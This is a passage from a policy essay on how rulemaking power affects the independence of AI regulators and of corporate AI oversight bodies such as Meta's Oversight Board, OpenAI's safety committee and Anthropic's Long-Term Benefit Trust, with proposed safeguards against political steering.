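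Some also oppose a single regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should apply common principles instead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI in some way. When some of them gave evidence to the committee in February, they asked for closer cooperation and more money. They also warned that legal powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The data protection regulator said that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Existing regulators have an interest in this question, since a new body might take over some of their work.

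The government seems to be moving in another direction. In 2024 it promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but the latest King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, contained no AI bill. *AI*, a briefing by the charity Glitch, points out that the government instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' duty to support economic growth. Ministers could use such a duty to influence an AI regulator openly, without commenting on any draft.

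### How the bodies compare

These arrangements are too new to show how rulemaking power affects independence. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. New York's office has not opened, California's criteria for auditors are not due until 2028, and the two national regulators are only proposals. New York will probably provide the first useful evidence, especially if its office publishes a draft rule and later changes it. Researchers could then ask whether public comments, the superintendent or the governor's staff prompted the changes.

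| Body | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who can stop it | Who appoints its leaders | Grade of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Its staff | The Commission | The Commission, then Parliament or the Council for delegated acts, or national officials for implementing acts | The Commission | Informal; the Commission itself is the formal agenda-setter for delegated acts |
| EU scientific panel | Its experts send alerts | The Commission decides whether to act | The Commission | The Commission selects the experts | Informal |
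| New York AI office | Its staff | The office | The courts, or legislators by changing the law | The governor appoints the superintendent above it | Full over how the Act works, informal over changes to it |
| California Department of Technology | Recommends new definitions | The legislature | The legislature or the governor | The governor | Informal |
| California Government Operations Agency | Writes criteria for auditors | The agency | The courts, or legislators by changing the law | The governor | Full, but only over auditors who seek recognition |
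| Illinois agency | Recommends updates to the Act | The legislature | The legislature or the governor | The governor | Informal over the Act's main duties |
| Proposed US Department of AI | Its staff | The department | The courts, or Congress by changing the law | The president, with the Senate's consent | Full |
| Proposed British AI regulator | The regulator | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Formal if ministers or Parliament must approve its codes, full if not |

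## Does the same trade-off appear inside companies?

AI companies have created their own overseers, such as safety committees, trusts and outside boards. Executives can pressure these bodies much as ministers pressure regulators. But none of the best-known ones has formal agenda-setting power over general rules, the power that matters most in Ruffing's argument. Executives normally draft an AI company's safety rules, and the overseers approve them, advise on them or object. Companies therefore offer plenty of evidence about how overseers lose independence, but very little about whether drafting power makes the loss worse.

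### Who takes the minister's place?

Inside a company, management or a controlling shareholder has the politician's role, and the safety committee, trust or oversight board has the regulator's. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model in March, and the safety committee wants three more months of testing. The chief executive can wait for the decision or try to influence the members before they decide, just as a minister can when he expects a draft he won't like.

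The comparison is imperfect, partly because the legal hierarchy can be reversed. A board of directors outranks the chief executive and can dismiss him, so he cannot give orders to its safety committee. To influence it, he has to rely on what he tells the members, his part in choosing them, and his support among staff and investors. A safety team of ordinary employees is weaker, more like a government department under a minister.

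Owners may also lawfully direct their company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could use his ordinary rights as a shareholder to replace directors who opposed him on safety. A company can also rewrite its safety policy at a single board meeting, whereas a minister usually needs parliament to change a regulator's founding law.

Outsiders see much less of disputes inside companies than of those inside EU agencies. Researchers could read the agencies' board minutes, but companies keep theirs private, and most accounts of their disputes come from company announcements or from people who took part. Economists have partly avoided this problem by studying board decisions that become public, such as dismissing chief executives and setting their pay.

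### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Because an uninformed boss does best to follow an informed subordinate's advice, the subordinate can have real authority without any legal right to it. Unlike the regulator's power in the setter model, which comes from procedure, the subordinate's power comes from information. The subordinate may therefore get nearly everything they propose, even though the boss is free to change any of it.

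In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. Here, management is the boss and an in-house safety committee is the subordinate. Management learns the projects' values with probability *E*, and the committee does so with probability *e*. Management gains *B* from its own favourite project but only a fraction *α* of that from the committee's favourite. If management is informed, it chooses for itself. If only the committee is informed, management approves its proposal. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

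Management's expected gain, before the cost of its own research = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB*

The committee gets its preferred option only when management is uninformed, so its incentive to do research is proportional to (1 − *E*). The table uses invented numbers, with *B* set to 100 and the committee's chance of finding the answer set to 1 − *E*.

| | Management informed 20% of the time | Management informed 50% of the time |
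|---|---|---|
| Chance that the committee finds the answer | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that neither does | 16% | 25% |
| Management's gain if aims are close (*α* = 0.9) | 78 | 73 |
| Management's gain if aims differ more (*α* = 0.6) | 58 | 65 |

When management and a committee have similar aims, management does worse by looking into more decisions, even if its own research takes no resources. It gains little by overruling a committee it mostly agrees with, and the committee puts in less effort when management gets more involved. When their aims differ more, management does better by getting more involved. This makes precise competence-control theory's warning that control can weaken expertise, and shows why a boss might accept the damage.

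The threat of being overruled can affect what people report as well as how hard they work. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's may withhold early findings, because a better-informed boss overrules more often. A safety team, for example, might keep a worrying but preliminary test result to itself until it was sure. When the subordinate and boss largely agree, working under a boss can instead encourage the subordinate to share information.

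Closer checks can discourage effort, but they make people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. Confirming that staff ran a required safety test is a check of this kind. Deciding which tests a new AI system needs is closer to the problem in the theoretical model, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

Urgency also shifts real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will soon be obsolete and a boss who can investigate it only after a subordinate proposes it. She investigates briefly or not at all, because delay shortens the time in which the product can earn money. An AI model may lead its rivals for only a few months. If a board has a week to review a release, it will probably approve what management recommends, even though it has the legal right to refuse.

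In that example the directors are the boss and management is the informed subordinate, as is usual in an AI company. Management also decides how much the directors learn. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. Independent boards monitor harder, so he may tell them less. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be the better choice, because the extra information it receives can outweigh its weaker monitoring.

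Here, more power means less information, whereas Ruffing's agencies gained power but lost some of their independence. The result is theoretical, and a board that serves shareholders best might still do too little for the public, who would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive they supervise. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010. They called directors "co-opted" if they had joined the board after the chief executive took office, because the chief executive had probably influenced their appointment. On average, 69 per cent of directors were independent by the conventional definition, but 47 per cent were co-opted.

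Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation above average, or roughly eight directors in ten instead of five. Chief executives of companies with this higher share were also paid about 7 per cent more, some $345,000 a year, but their pay was not more closely linked to performance. The conventional measure of board independence explained little, but boards with more independent directors who predated the chief executive dismissed poor performers more readily and paid less.

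Some of these results are more reliable than others. Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, so an executive who left at 55 for a better job would count as dismissed. They also found that investment rose by about 3 per cent of its average with the same increase in co-option, but the effect was not significant when they compared companies within industries instead of following each company over time.

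A powerful chief executive might also secure both a friendly board and high pay, without the first causing the second. To test for this, the researchers used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The change was meant to make boards more independent of management, but companies that fell short appointed new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. The main results mostly held in this test too.

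*The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that such boards promote innovation by protecting managers' careers when a risky project fails. This protection is less desirable if the failure is an unsafe release.

These findings resemble the evidence that European politicians place party allies in well-protected regulatory posts, since in both settings people can gain influence through appointments instead of instructions. But Coles and colleagues did not test whether chief executives try harder to place allies on boards with more power. Their study supports the idea that appointments weaken supervision, but does not show why executives want to weaken it.

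### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social media platforms. Its decisions on single cases are binding, but its role on policy is only advisory. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook, as Meta was then called, promised to carry out case decisions promptly and treated policy proposals as recommendations. If the board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta must do so, and must also restore identical posts where it can, but it may refuse to change the rule under which it removed the post.

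Facebook helped choose the Oversight Board's members but gave up the right to dismiss them. The company picked four co-chairs, who then worked with it to select 16 more members, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). The board was to choose new members alone once it reached its full size of up to 40. A separate trust formally appoints and removes members and reviews the budget, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). A company owned by the trust employs the staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. On paper, the board's members and staff are better protected than those at many public regulators.

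Meta still funds the Oversight Board. In May 2026 the board announced $13 million in new funding to keep it running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that Meta's previous commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half of one earlier year's funding, though the trust may have money left over. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites a Platformer report that Meta had considered withdrawing all its support. Nobody has shown that Meta was reacting to a particular decision, but a board that must ask for money every few years has a reason to avoid angering the company.

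Meta also controls when the board enters a policy debate. Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users. In April the board criticised the change as hasty. In November Meta asked the board for advice on extending the notes to other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the board listed conditions, such as armed conflict or an approaching major election, under which Meta should exclude a country or delay the rollout there. The board did not tell Meta to stop, and by then the company had chosen the general policy.

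Meta has carried out 75 per cent of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to Social Media Today. Like the adoption rates of EU agencies, this figure can't show how important the accepted proposals were or which ideas the members dropped before proposing them. But the members do criticise Meta publicly. In October 2026 the co-chairs issued a statement on its handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

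The board fits Ruffing's account of informal agenda-setters fairly well on policy, where it has some influence and speaks freely. Her argument implies that Meta would interfere more in individual cases, where the board's decisions are binding. There is no public evidence of that, perhaps because a single post rarely matters enough for Meta to interfere, or because any pressure would be private.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

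OpenAI's directors had far more power than Meta's Oversight Board, but most of those who used it lost their seats within days. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

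The employees and investors could not legally overrule the directors, but they could make the directors' choice worthless, because the non-profit would have had little to control in a company without staff or money. In the setter model, the threat to leave made the fallback much worse for the board, which then accepted an agreement it would otherwise have refused.

One of the departing directors, Helen Toner, later described a board that had formal authority but lacked information. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with a rival's. If so, he was trying to change the board's membership before the directors used their power against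 him.

The new board disputed that safety concerns had caused Altman's dismissal. A law firm's review for OpenAI found in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't properly compare the two accounts. In either version, the conflict was about the power to dismiss a chief executive and had little to do with writing rules.

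In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its members. He left it in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California about the committee's role. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, but only observes the company's board meetings.

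Staff and executives still write the thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. If the committee thought the cybersecurity threshold was too high, it could stop a model or press the full board to intervene, but it could not draft a new threshold that management had to accept or send back.

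The committee's members come from the Foundation's board. By the end of 2024, Adam D'Angelo was the only director besides Altman who had joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. By Coles and colleagues' measure, almost the whole board was co-opted. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the directors are loyal to Altman, because the measure is based on when they joined, not on who picked them or how they vote.

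### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Anthropic gave a group of outsiders less direct influence over its rules. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic planned for them to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

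The trustees cannot draft a safety rule or stop a release. They can only choose directors who might. An executive therefore gains less from early pressure on the trust's daily work, because there is no draft to influence, and the choice of trustees matters more. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the 2023 announcement did not give the percentage.

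Directors elected by the trust also show a limit of the research on co-option. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every outside director joined during his tenure and would count as co-opted, even though a director chosen by independent trustees may owe him nothing. A better test would be who nominated a director and who can remove her.

Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the directors approved them after consulting the trust. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A comprehensive rewrite, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead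 over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone, while less careful developers continued, could make the world less safe. Critics could answer that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when the company gave itself permission to continue. Both arguments are about what the policy should contain. Management's ability to propose a weaker commitment, and the company's ability to adopt it without anyone else's approval, matter more for the independence of the policy's overseers.

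No public evidence suggests that executives pressured the trustees over the rewrite. The executives had little need to, since the trust had only a right to be consulted. The trustees may also have agreed with the change. If they disagreed, their strongest response would have been to elect different directors, which is slower than objecting to a draft and likely to cause a much larger conflict.

### The committees in the White House Accord

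The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends this kind of internal oversight to six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

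- Technical controls monitor what a model can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them separately.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

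The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), gives the committee the task "to oversee and receive reports". It does not mention a right to write safety rules or halt a release. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the companies will draft the rules that auditors judge them against. According to Business Standard, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

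The accord's most useful feature is probably that it gives the committee a second source of information. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a committee that knows only what management tells it will mostly approve what management wants. An auditor who reports directly to the committee could change that, provided management does not choose the auditor, set the questions or edit the report. The accord leaves these details to each company.

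Committee members could also meet the usual definition of independence and still be co-opted. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg's votes would decide whether they kept their seats.

### How much of the public-sector argument carries over?

The bodies described here have different powers, but none of them controls the drafting of general rules.

| Body | Who proposes general rules | Who can change them | Who appoints the members | What the body can do itself |
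|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, sometimes on the board's recommendation | Meta | A trust, after selection in which Meta took part | Decide single cases |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Staff and management | Management, unless the board reverses its decision | The Foundation's board | Require safeguards or halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | The directors, after consulting the trust | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elect and remove some directors |
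| Committees under the White House Accord | The companies, individually and together | Each company | Each company's board, whose members the shareholders normally elect | Oversee controls and follow up problems |

The argument about appointments carries over best to companies. On this point, the company evidence is stronger in one respect than the public-sector evidence, because Coles and colleagues linked how directors joined boards to the decisions those boards made, while Ennser-Jedenastik did not examine what party allies did in office.

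Early influence matters in companies too, but executives already run the drafting process, whereas a minister has to get into an independent regulator's. In companies, the overseers have to find a way in. In this respect, management is more like the formal agenda-setter than the safety committee is. The directors could legally rewrite a safety policy line by line, but they rarely have the time or technical knowledge.

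Majone's credibility argument applies only partly to companies. A company gains trust from customers, staff and governments by limiting its own freedom, which may help explain why Meta kept paying for a board that criticises it. But the company can usually remove the limit once it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general are probably harder to abandon, because public officials outside the company can object.

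The central claim, that drafting power itself attracts intervention, has not been tested in companies. A fair test would need a company where the safety committee wrote the conditions for releasing models and management could only accept them or send them back. Researchers could then see whether executives began to attend the drafting meetings, restrict the committee's information or replace its members. They would need access to minutes and internal drafts, which no AI company has offered so far.

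## Which safeguards limit intervention, and when is intervention legitimate?

Political intervention in a regulator's work is sometimes legitimate. A minister who asks for a longer reporting deadline might be favouring one company, or she might be speaking for voters who fear a strict rule would drive small developers out of business. Before choosing safeguards, lawmakers have to decide which kinds of intervention they want to prevent.

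### Should elected politicians decide technical rules?

Majone defends independent regulators mainly because they make a government's promises believable. He also argues that democratic politicians have little reason to adopt policies whose benefits will come later, because they hold power only until the next election. AI safety rules could suffer from this because companies bear the costs at once, while the benefit of preventing an accident may be years away and hard to see.

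He accepts that an independent regulator has less democratic legitimacy, because elected politicians can give it their powers but not the legitimacy they received from voters. He would hold the regulator to account in other ways, such as making it explain its decisions and letting courts review them, without letting politicians direct it.

Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, object that this argument covers fewer rules than Majone supposes. On their reading, he assumes that regulation corrects market failures in ways that benefit some people and harm nobody. They agree that a body outside politics could make such rules. But many real regulations create winners and losers, and they find no reason in his work to exclude those regulations from democratic debate.

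They place decisions on a scale, with product safety standards at one end because there are few correct answers and lawmakers have largely settled who bears the costs. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by rules that create or regulate markets. Public spending is at the other end because it openly moves money from some groups to others.

AI rules would fall along much of this scale. The format of an incident report is close to the technical end. A 72-hour deadline for filing the report is further along, because a company with engineers on call all night can meet it more easily than a start-up can. A rule on whether companies may release a dangerous but useful model would affect profits, jobs and public safety, and no test result could settle how to weigh them.

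Follesdal and Hix also think that good results are not enough to justify an unelected rule-maker. Even if a regulator makes sensible rules today, citizens need a mechanism, such as elections, that makes sensible rules likely in future. People also form many of their opinions through public debate, so experts who settle a question without that debate can't know what the public would have wanted after hearing the arguments. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* is more favourable to unelected bodies. It concedes that they fit poorly with a purely electoral idea of democracy, but argues that they suit one that values checks on power, because they can prevent corruption and protect minorities.

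A minister might intervene to correct a regulator that had grown too close to the industry, or because the industry had asked her to. Andrew Moravcsik argues that narrow interests can capture elections more easily than isolated regulators. Follesdal and Hix reply that independent regulators are highly prone to capture, mainly because the companies they regulate lobby them heavily. In AI, a few companies have much of the knowledge about the most advanced models, so a regulator can hardly avoid relying on them. The OECD's *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025) accepts that companies provide useful expertise but warns that their involvement can become undue influence.

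Too much insulation may also provoke the intervention it is meant to prevent. *Limited Politicisation*, an article on EU competition law, cites research by Onoda showing that politicians less often challenge the mandates of regulators with less power, such as those that only advise ministers. Onoda's explanation is that people who can't contest a decision inside the regulatory process take the dispute into public politics, where it is harder to control. This supports the idea that power attracts intervention, although the research concerns open disputes about what regulators are for, not private pressure on their drafts. The White House's treatment of CAISI also shows that an advisory role doesn't guarantee protection from intervention.

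### A test for legitimate intervention

Majone accepts that elected politicians may sometimes overrule a regulator, so he and his critics disagree less than they might seem to. A pollution rule might eliminate many jobs, and a pollution regulator has no authority to decide how many job losses to accept for cleaner water. But Majone wants politicians to overrule regulators openly, under a known procedure that is neither too easy nor too difficult. A regulator isn't independent if politicians can overrule it without effort, but it may lose its legitimacy if overruling it is nearly impossible.

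These conditions suggest four questions to ask about any intervention:

- **Public:** Can outsiders find out that the politician intervened and what she asked for?
- **Reasoned:** Did she give reasons that other people can check?
- **Lawful:** Did she have the legal power to do it?
- **Open to challenge:** Can the regulator, a court or parliament respond effectively?

German merger control comes close to meeting all four. The Federal Cartel Office can block a merger that would create or strengthen a dominant company. The companies may then ask the economics minister to allow it on the grounds that it would benefit the wider economy. The minister must weigh those benefits against the Cartel Office's findings and obtain an opinion from the Monopoly Commission, another independent body. Majone reports that ministers rarely overrule the office, because doing so is publicly visible and very damaging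 politically.

A determined minister can still overrule a regulator. One German minister allowed the carmaker Daimler-Benz to merge with the aerospace company MBB after the Cartel Office had refused, and disregarded the president of the Monopoly Commission. But courts can examine how a minister reached a decision. In 2016 a Düsseldorf court suspended a minister's permission for a supermarket merger, partly because it thought he had held undocumented private talks with the companies that wanted the merger.

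Applied to some of the interventions described in earlier sections, the test gives mixed results.

| Intervention | Public? | Reasoned? | Lawful? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German minister allows a blocked merger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in court |
| European Commission amends the payment-card standard | Yes, except for its comments before submission | Yes | The EBA disputed part of it | Yes, by the EBA, the Parliament and the Council |
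| British ministers replace the CMA's chair | Yes | Only in general terms | Apparently | Hardly |
| White House stops CAISI's publications | Only through press reports | Not publicly | Probably, since no law protects the centre | Hardly |

An intervention can pass the test and still be unwise, because the test covers how a politician acts, not what she wants. Lawfulness alone is also a weak protection. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, an American president can lawfully dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason.

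Private conversations between a regulator and its overseers in government can be legitimate. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) argues that autonomy should be compatible with "helpful feedback loops" between the two. A ministry lawyer who notices that a draft contradicts an existing law, for example, should be able to tell the drafters immediately. Her comment would be legitimate if the regulator later published it with the draft.

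### Which safeguards affect drafting?

In the setter model, a safeguard can reduce private steering by making it harder or by making it easier for the politician to change the rule openly. This gives another reason for Majone's advice about overruling, since a politician who can almost never overrule a regulator openly has more to gain from influencing it privately.

Many familiar safeguards protect the regulator from dismissal, budget cuts or unexplained rejection. They affect drafting only indirectly, by making a politician's threats less believable.

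| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | Evidence on independence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Dismissal | Direct but modest, for legal protection as a whole |
| Shared appointment | Choice of an ally | No direct test by Hanretty and Koop or Ennser-Jedenastik |
| Secure funding | Punishment through the budget | Indirect, from the OECD's practical guidance |
| Published record of contacts | Steering during drafting | Indirect |
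| Written reasons for returned drafts | Unexplained rejection | Indirect, from individual disputes |
| Deadline after which a draft takes effect | Blocking by delay | The EU financial agencies offer no test |
| Networks of other regulators | Steering during drafting, and loss of powers | Direct, but from small comparisons |
| Broad consultation | Steering during drafting | Indirect, since the main study measures authority |
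| Separate risk assessment | Steering of the scientific findings | Indirect, from the EU food agency |
| Power limited to technical thresholds | The gain from steering | Indirect, from disputes over financial rules |

### Protecting leaders and budgets

A regulator's head with a fixed term can refuse a minister's request without losing her job. In *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, Hanretty and Koop (2011) used data on 175 regulators worldwide to criticise the usual measures of legal independence. Ruffing and Weinrich cite Hanretty and Koop's argument that a minister's power to dismiss a head during her term matters much more than who appointed her.

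Ennser-Jedenastik found more party allies among the heads of well-protected regulators, so appointment still matters when the post is secure. Lawmakers could combine fixed terms with shared appointment, requiring a minister and a parliamentary committee to agree on the head. Shared appointment would make it harder for the minister to choose an ally, and the fixed term would make it harder for the next government to dismiss the person chosen. Some American commissions also spread control through boards with several members and requirements for partisan balance, which are among the features Datla and Revesz looked for in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*.

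If the two appointing authorities can't agree, the post stays empty, and the minister may be able to appoint an acting head without a fixed term. A new government may also have to work for years with a regulator whose views voters have just rejected. In the United States, Congress can probably no longer give this protection to the leaders of a body that makes and enforces binding rules.

Job security does not make a regulator independent if its head chooses not to act independently. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, argues that agency leaders have often given up their independence voluntarily. A fixed term for the head also does little to protect the staff who write the drafts. For example, an official on loan from the ministry may expect to return there and hope for promotion. Armiento (2019) lists staff behaviour, leadership and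 money among the five subjects of the OECD's guidance on protecting regulators. That guidance, OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence*, draws on the experience of more than 80 regulators, so it offers practical advice more than a test of what works.

Secure funding makes it harder for a minister to punish a regulator for an unwelcome draft. A legislature can provide it by approving several years of spending at once or by letting the regulator charge the companies it oversees. The OECD lists finance as one way undue influence can reach a regulator. Annual budget approval gives a minister regular opportunities to apply pressure, although the OECD's warning does not show how often ministers use them.

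Secure funding weakens control by parliament, which may have good reason to cut the budget of a wasteful regulator. Funding a regulator by charging companies carries a further risk in AI. If three developers paid most of the regulator's costs, it could face a shortfall when one moved its work abroad, and it might hesitate to make rules that any of them strongly disliked.

### Putting contacts and objections on record

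Publishing a record of contacts is a direct safeguard against steering. When an AI regulator released a draft, it would also release the comments it had received from ministers, officials and companies, with a note on what it changed in response. A minister could still ask for a longer deadline, but she would have to defend the request later. The record would also show whether the idea had come from a developer's lobbyist.

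Joosen and colleagues could study the Commission's early comments because EU agencies' board minutes recorded them. They did not test whether officials intervene less when they know outsiders will read the record. Officials could respond to publication by moving the contact to phone calls or party meetings. Publication might also discourage frank advice that would have improved the draft. Some comments on AI rules would reveal security weaknesses, so the regulator might have to disclose that the contact took place but withhold the details for a time.

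A duty to return drafts with written reasons applies later, when the minister has the finished text. Majone quotes Martin Shapiro's argument that officials who must give reasons are likely to make more reasonable decisions and are easier for the public to watch. Reasons also give courts and outside experts something to examine. Majone describes Britain in the 1990s, where one critic thought the law encouraged regulators not to explain their decisions because this prevented courts from reviewing them. A minister who could reject a draft without giving reasons would be protected from review in the same way.

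The payment-card dispute suggests that written reasons make disagreements public, although they did not stop the Commission from commenting beforehand. They could even encourage early pressure, because a minister who has to write a careful public letter to return a draft has more reason to speak privately with the drafters first. A duty to give reasons therefore works best with a record of such contacts, which removes some of the advantage of speaking privately.

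Ministers can also block a draft by doing nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a deadline, such as 60 days, after which the draft takes effect unless the minister has returned it. EU financial standards already have a similar rule at the last step, where they take effect if the Parliament and the Council stay silent. But a draft does not advance if the Commission stays silent, as its late decision on the payment-card standard showed.

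The main drawback of such a deadline is that a flawed draft might become law because a minister's office was busy or short of experts. The deadline would also remove an easy way to stop a rule, which would give the minister more reason to settle the text before the 60 days began. The experience of the EU financial agencies can't be used to judge how strong that effect would be, because the Commission has never faced such a deadline under their procedure.

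### Involving other regulators and the public

Networks can make a regulator harder to steer, as Ruffing argues about EU agencies that rely on national authorities. *Limited Politicisation* reports that politicians have challenged many independent regulators in recent years but have seldom taken their powers away, partly because foreign regulators in their networks support them and because EU law often requires countries to have independent authorities. More often, politicians have increased their control over regulators or ignored some of their decisions. A network may therefore protect a regulator's existence better than its day-to-day independence.

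AI institutes could use their networks to test models together. A government would find it harder to suppress a result that a partner abroad also had and could publish. This may be one reason the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared during the halt at CAISI. But joint work is slower and gives foreign governments a chance to influence the findings. If something goes wrong, citizens may also struggle to tell which government is responsible.

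Broad consultation can expose steering if the regulator publishes its draft before and after collecting comments. Readers would notice if the deadline for reporting incidents changed from 72 hours to a week although nobody outside the government had asked for it. *Limited Politicisation* adds that a regulator can settle conflicts during consultation before they become attacks on the regulator. In competition cases, for example, the Commission shows a company's proposed remedies to its customers and competitors before making them binding. An AI regulator could similarly ask hospitals and banks that use AI models, as well as developers, how quickly they need to hear about an incident.

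Companies usually have the most staff to answer consultations, so this safeguard can increase the risk of capture. Joosen and colleagues found that the Commission acts faster when an agency replies positively to comments, but that this effect was smaller when many EU-wide associations took part, possibly because the Commission suspected that the agency was serving powerful insiders. When the participants were diverse, the involvement of these associations was linked to faster adoption. The researchers regard these results as tentative, and the results concern an agency's authority with the Commission, not its independence from the Commission.

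### Giving the regulator less to decide

Lawmakers can separate the assessment of a risk from the choice of a rule, as the EU does with food. Follesdal and Hix themselves name food safety as a field where experts might work best without political interference, once lawmakers have set the standards. For incident reporting, an AI institute could measure how long companies took to discover the causes of past incidents and how much harm spread in the meantime. The minister would then choose the reporting deadline. If she chose a longer one, such as a week, she could say she accepted the extra risk to help small companies, without asking the scientists to change their estimate.

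The EU food agency often publishes findings that the Commission dislikes, which is encouraging, but its leaders have strong legal protection. CAISI had a similar role without that protection, and officials could stop its publications. An institute separated from rule-making therefore needs a legal duty to publish, though a minister could still choose which questions it studies. The institute also gives up influence over the rule, and its work still involves some value judgements, such as which incidents are serious enough to count.

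If the regulator can propose only technical thresholds, ministers have less reason to steer it, because less depends on each draft. For example, a legislature could require incident reports and let the regulator propose any deadline between 24 hours and seven days. The minister might still dislike the choice, but she would know in advance the worst deadline it could propose. According to Majone, narrow mandates also make it easier to judge whether the regulator has succeeded.

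It is hard to keep regulators to technical questions, though. The EU's financial agencies may not make policy choices in their standards, yet the dispute over pension funds' collateral was largely about policy. *Limited Politicisation* finds the same problem in competition law, where the seemingly precise standard of "consumer welfare" can include quality, variety and innovation as well as low prices. Economists can often support either side of a case. In AI, choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations looks technical but determines which companies have to pay for safety work. Narrow limits can also leave a regulator unable to respond to a new danger until the legislature acts.

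### One reporting rule under three designs

Suppose no rule on incident reporting exists. An AI regulator wants companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The minister would prefer a week but would rather have a 72-hour rule than none.

Under the first design, the regulator only advises. Under the second, the minister must accept or reject its draft and can't change the number. The third design also lets the regulator submit a draft, with several safeguards:

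- The regulator publishes its work plan, and releases all comments on a draft with the text.
- The minister has 60 days to return the draft with written reasons, after which it takes effect.
- If she and the regulator still disagree after one return, she can ask parliament to approve a different number.
- The minister and a parliamentary committee choose the head for a fixed term, and the budget covers several years.

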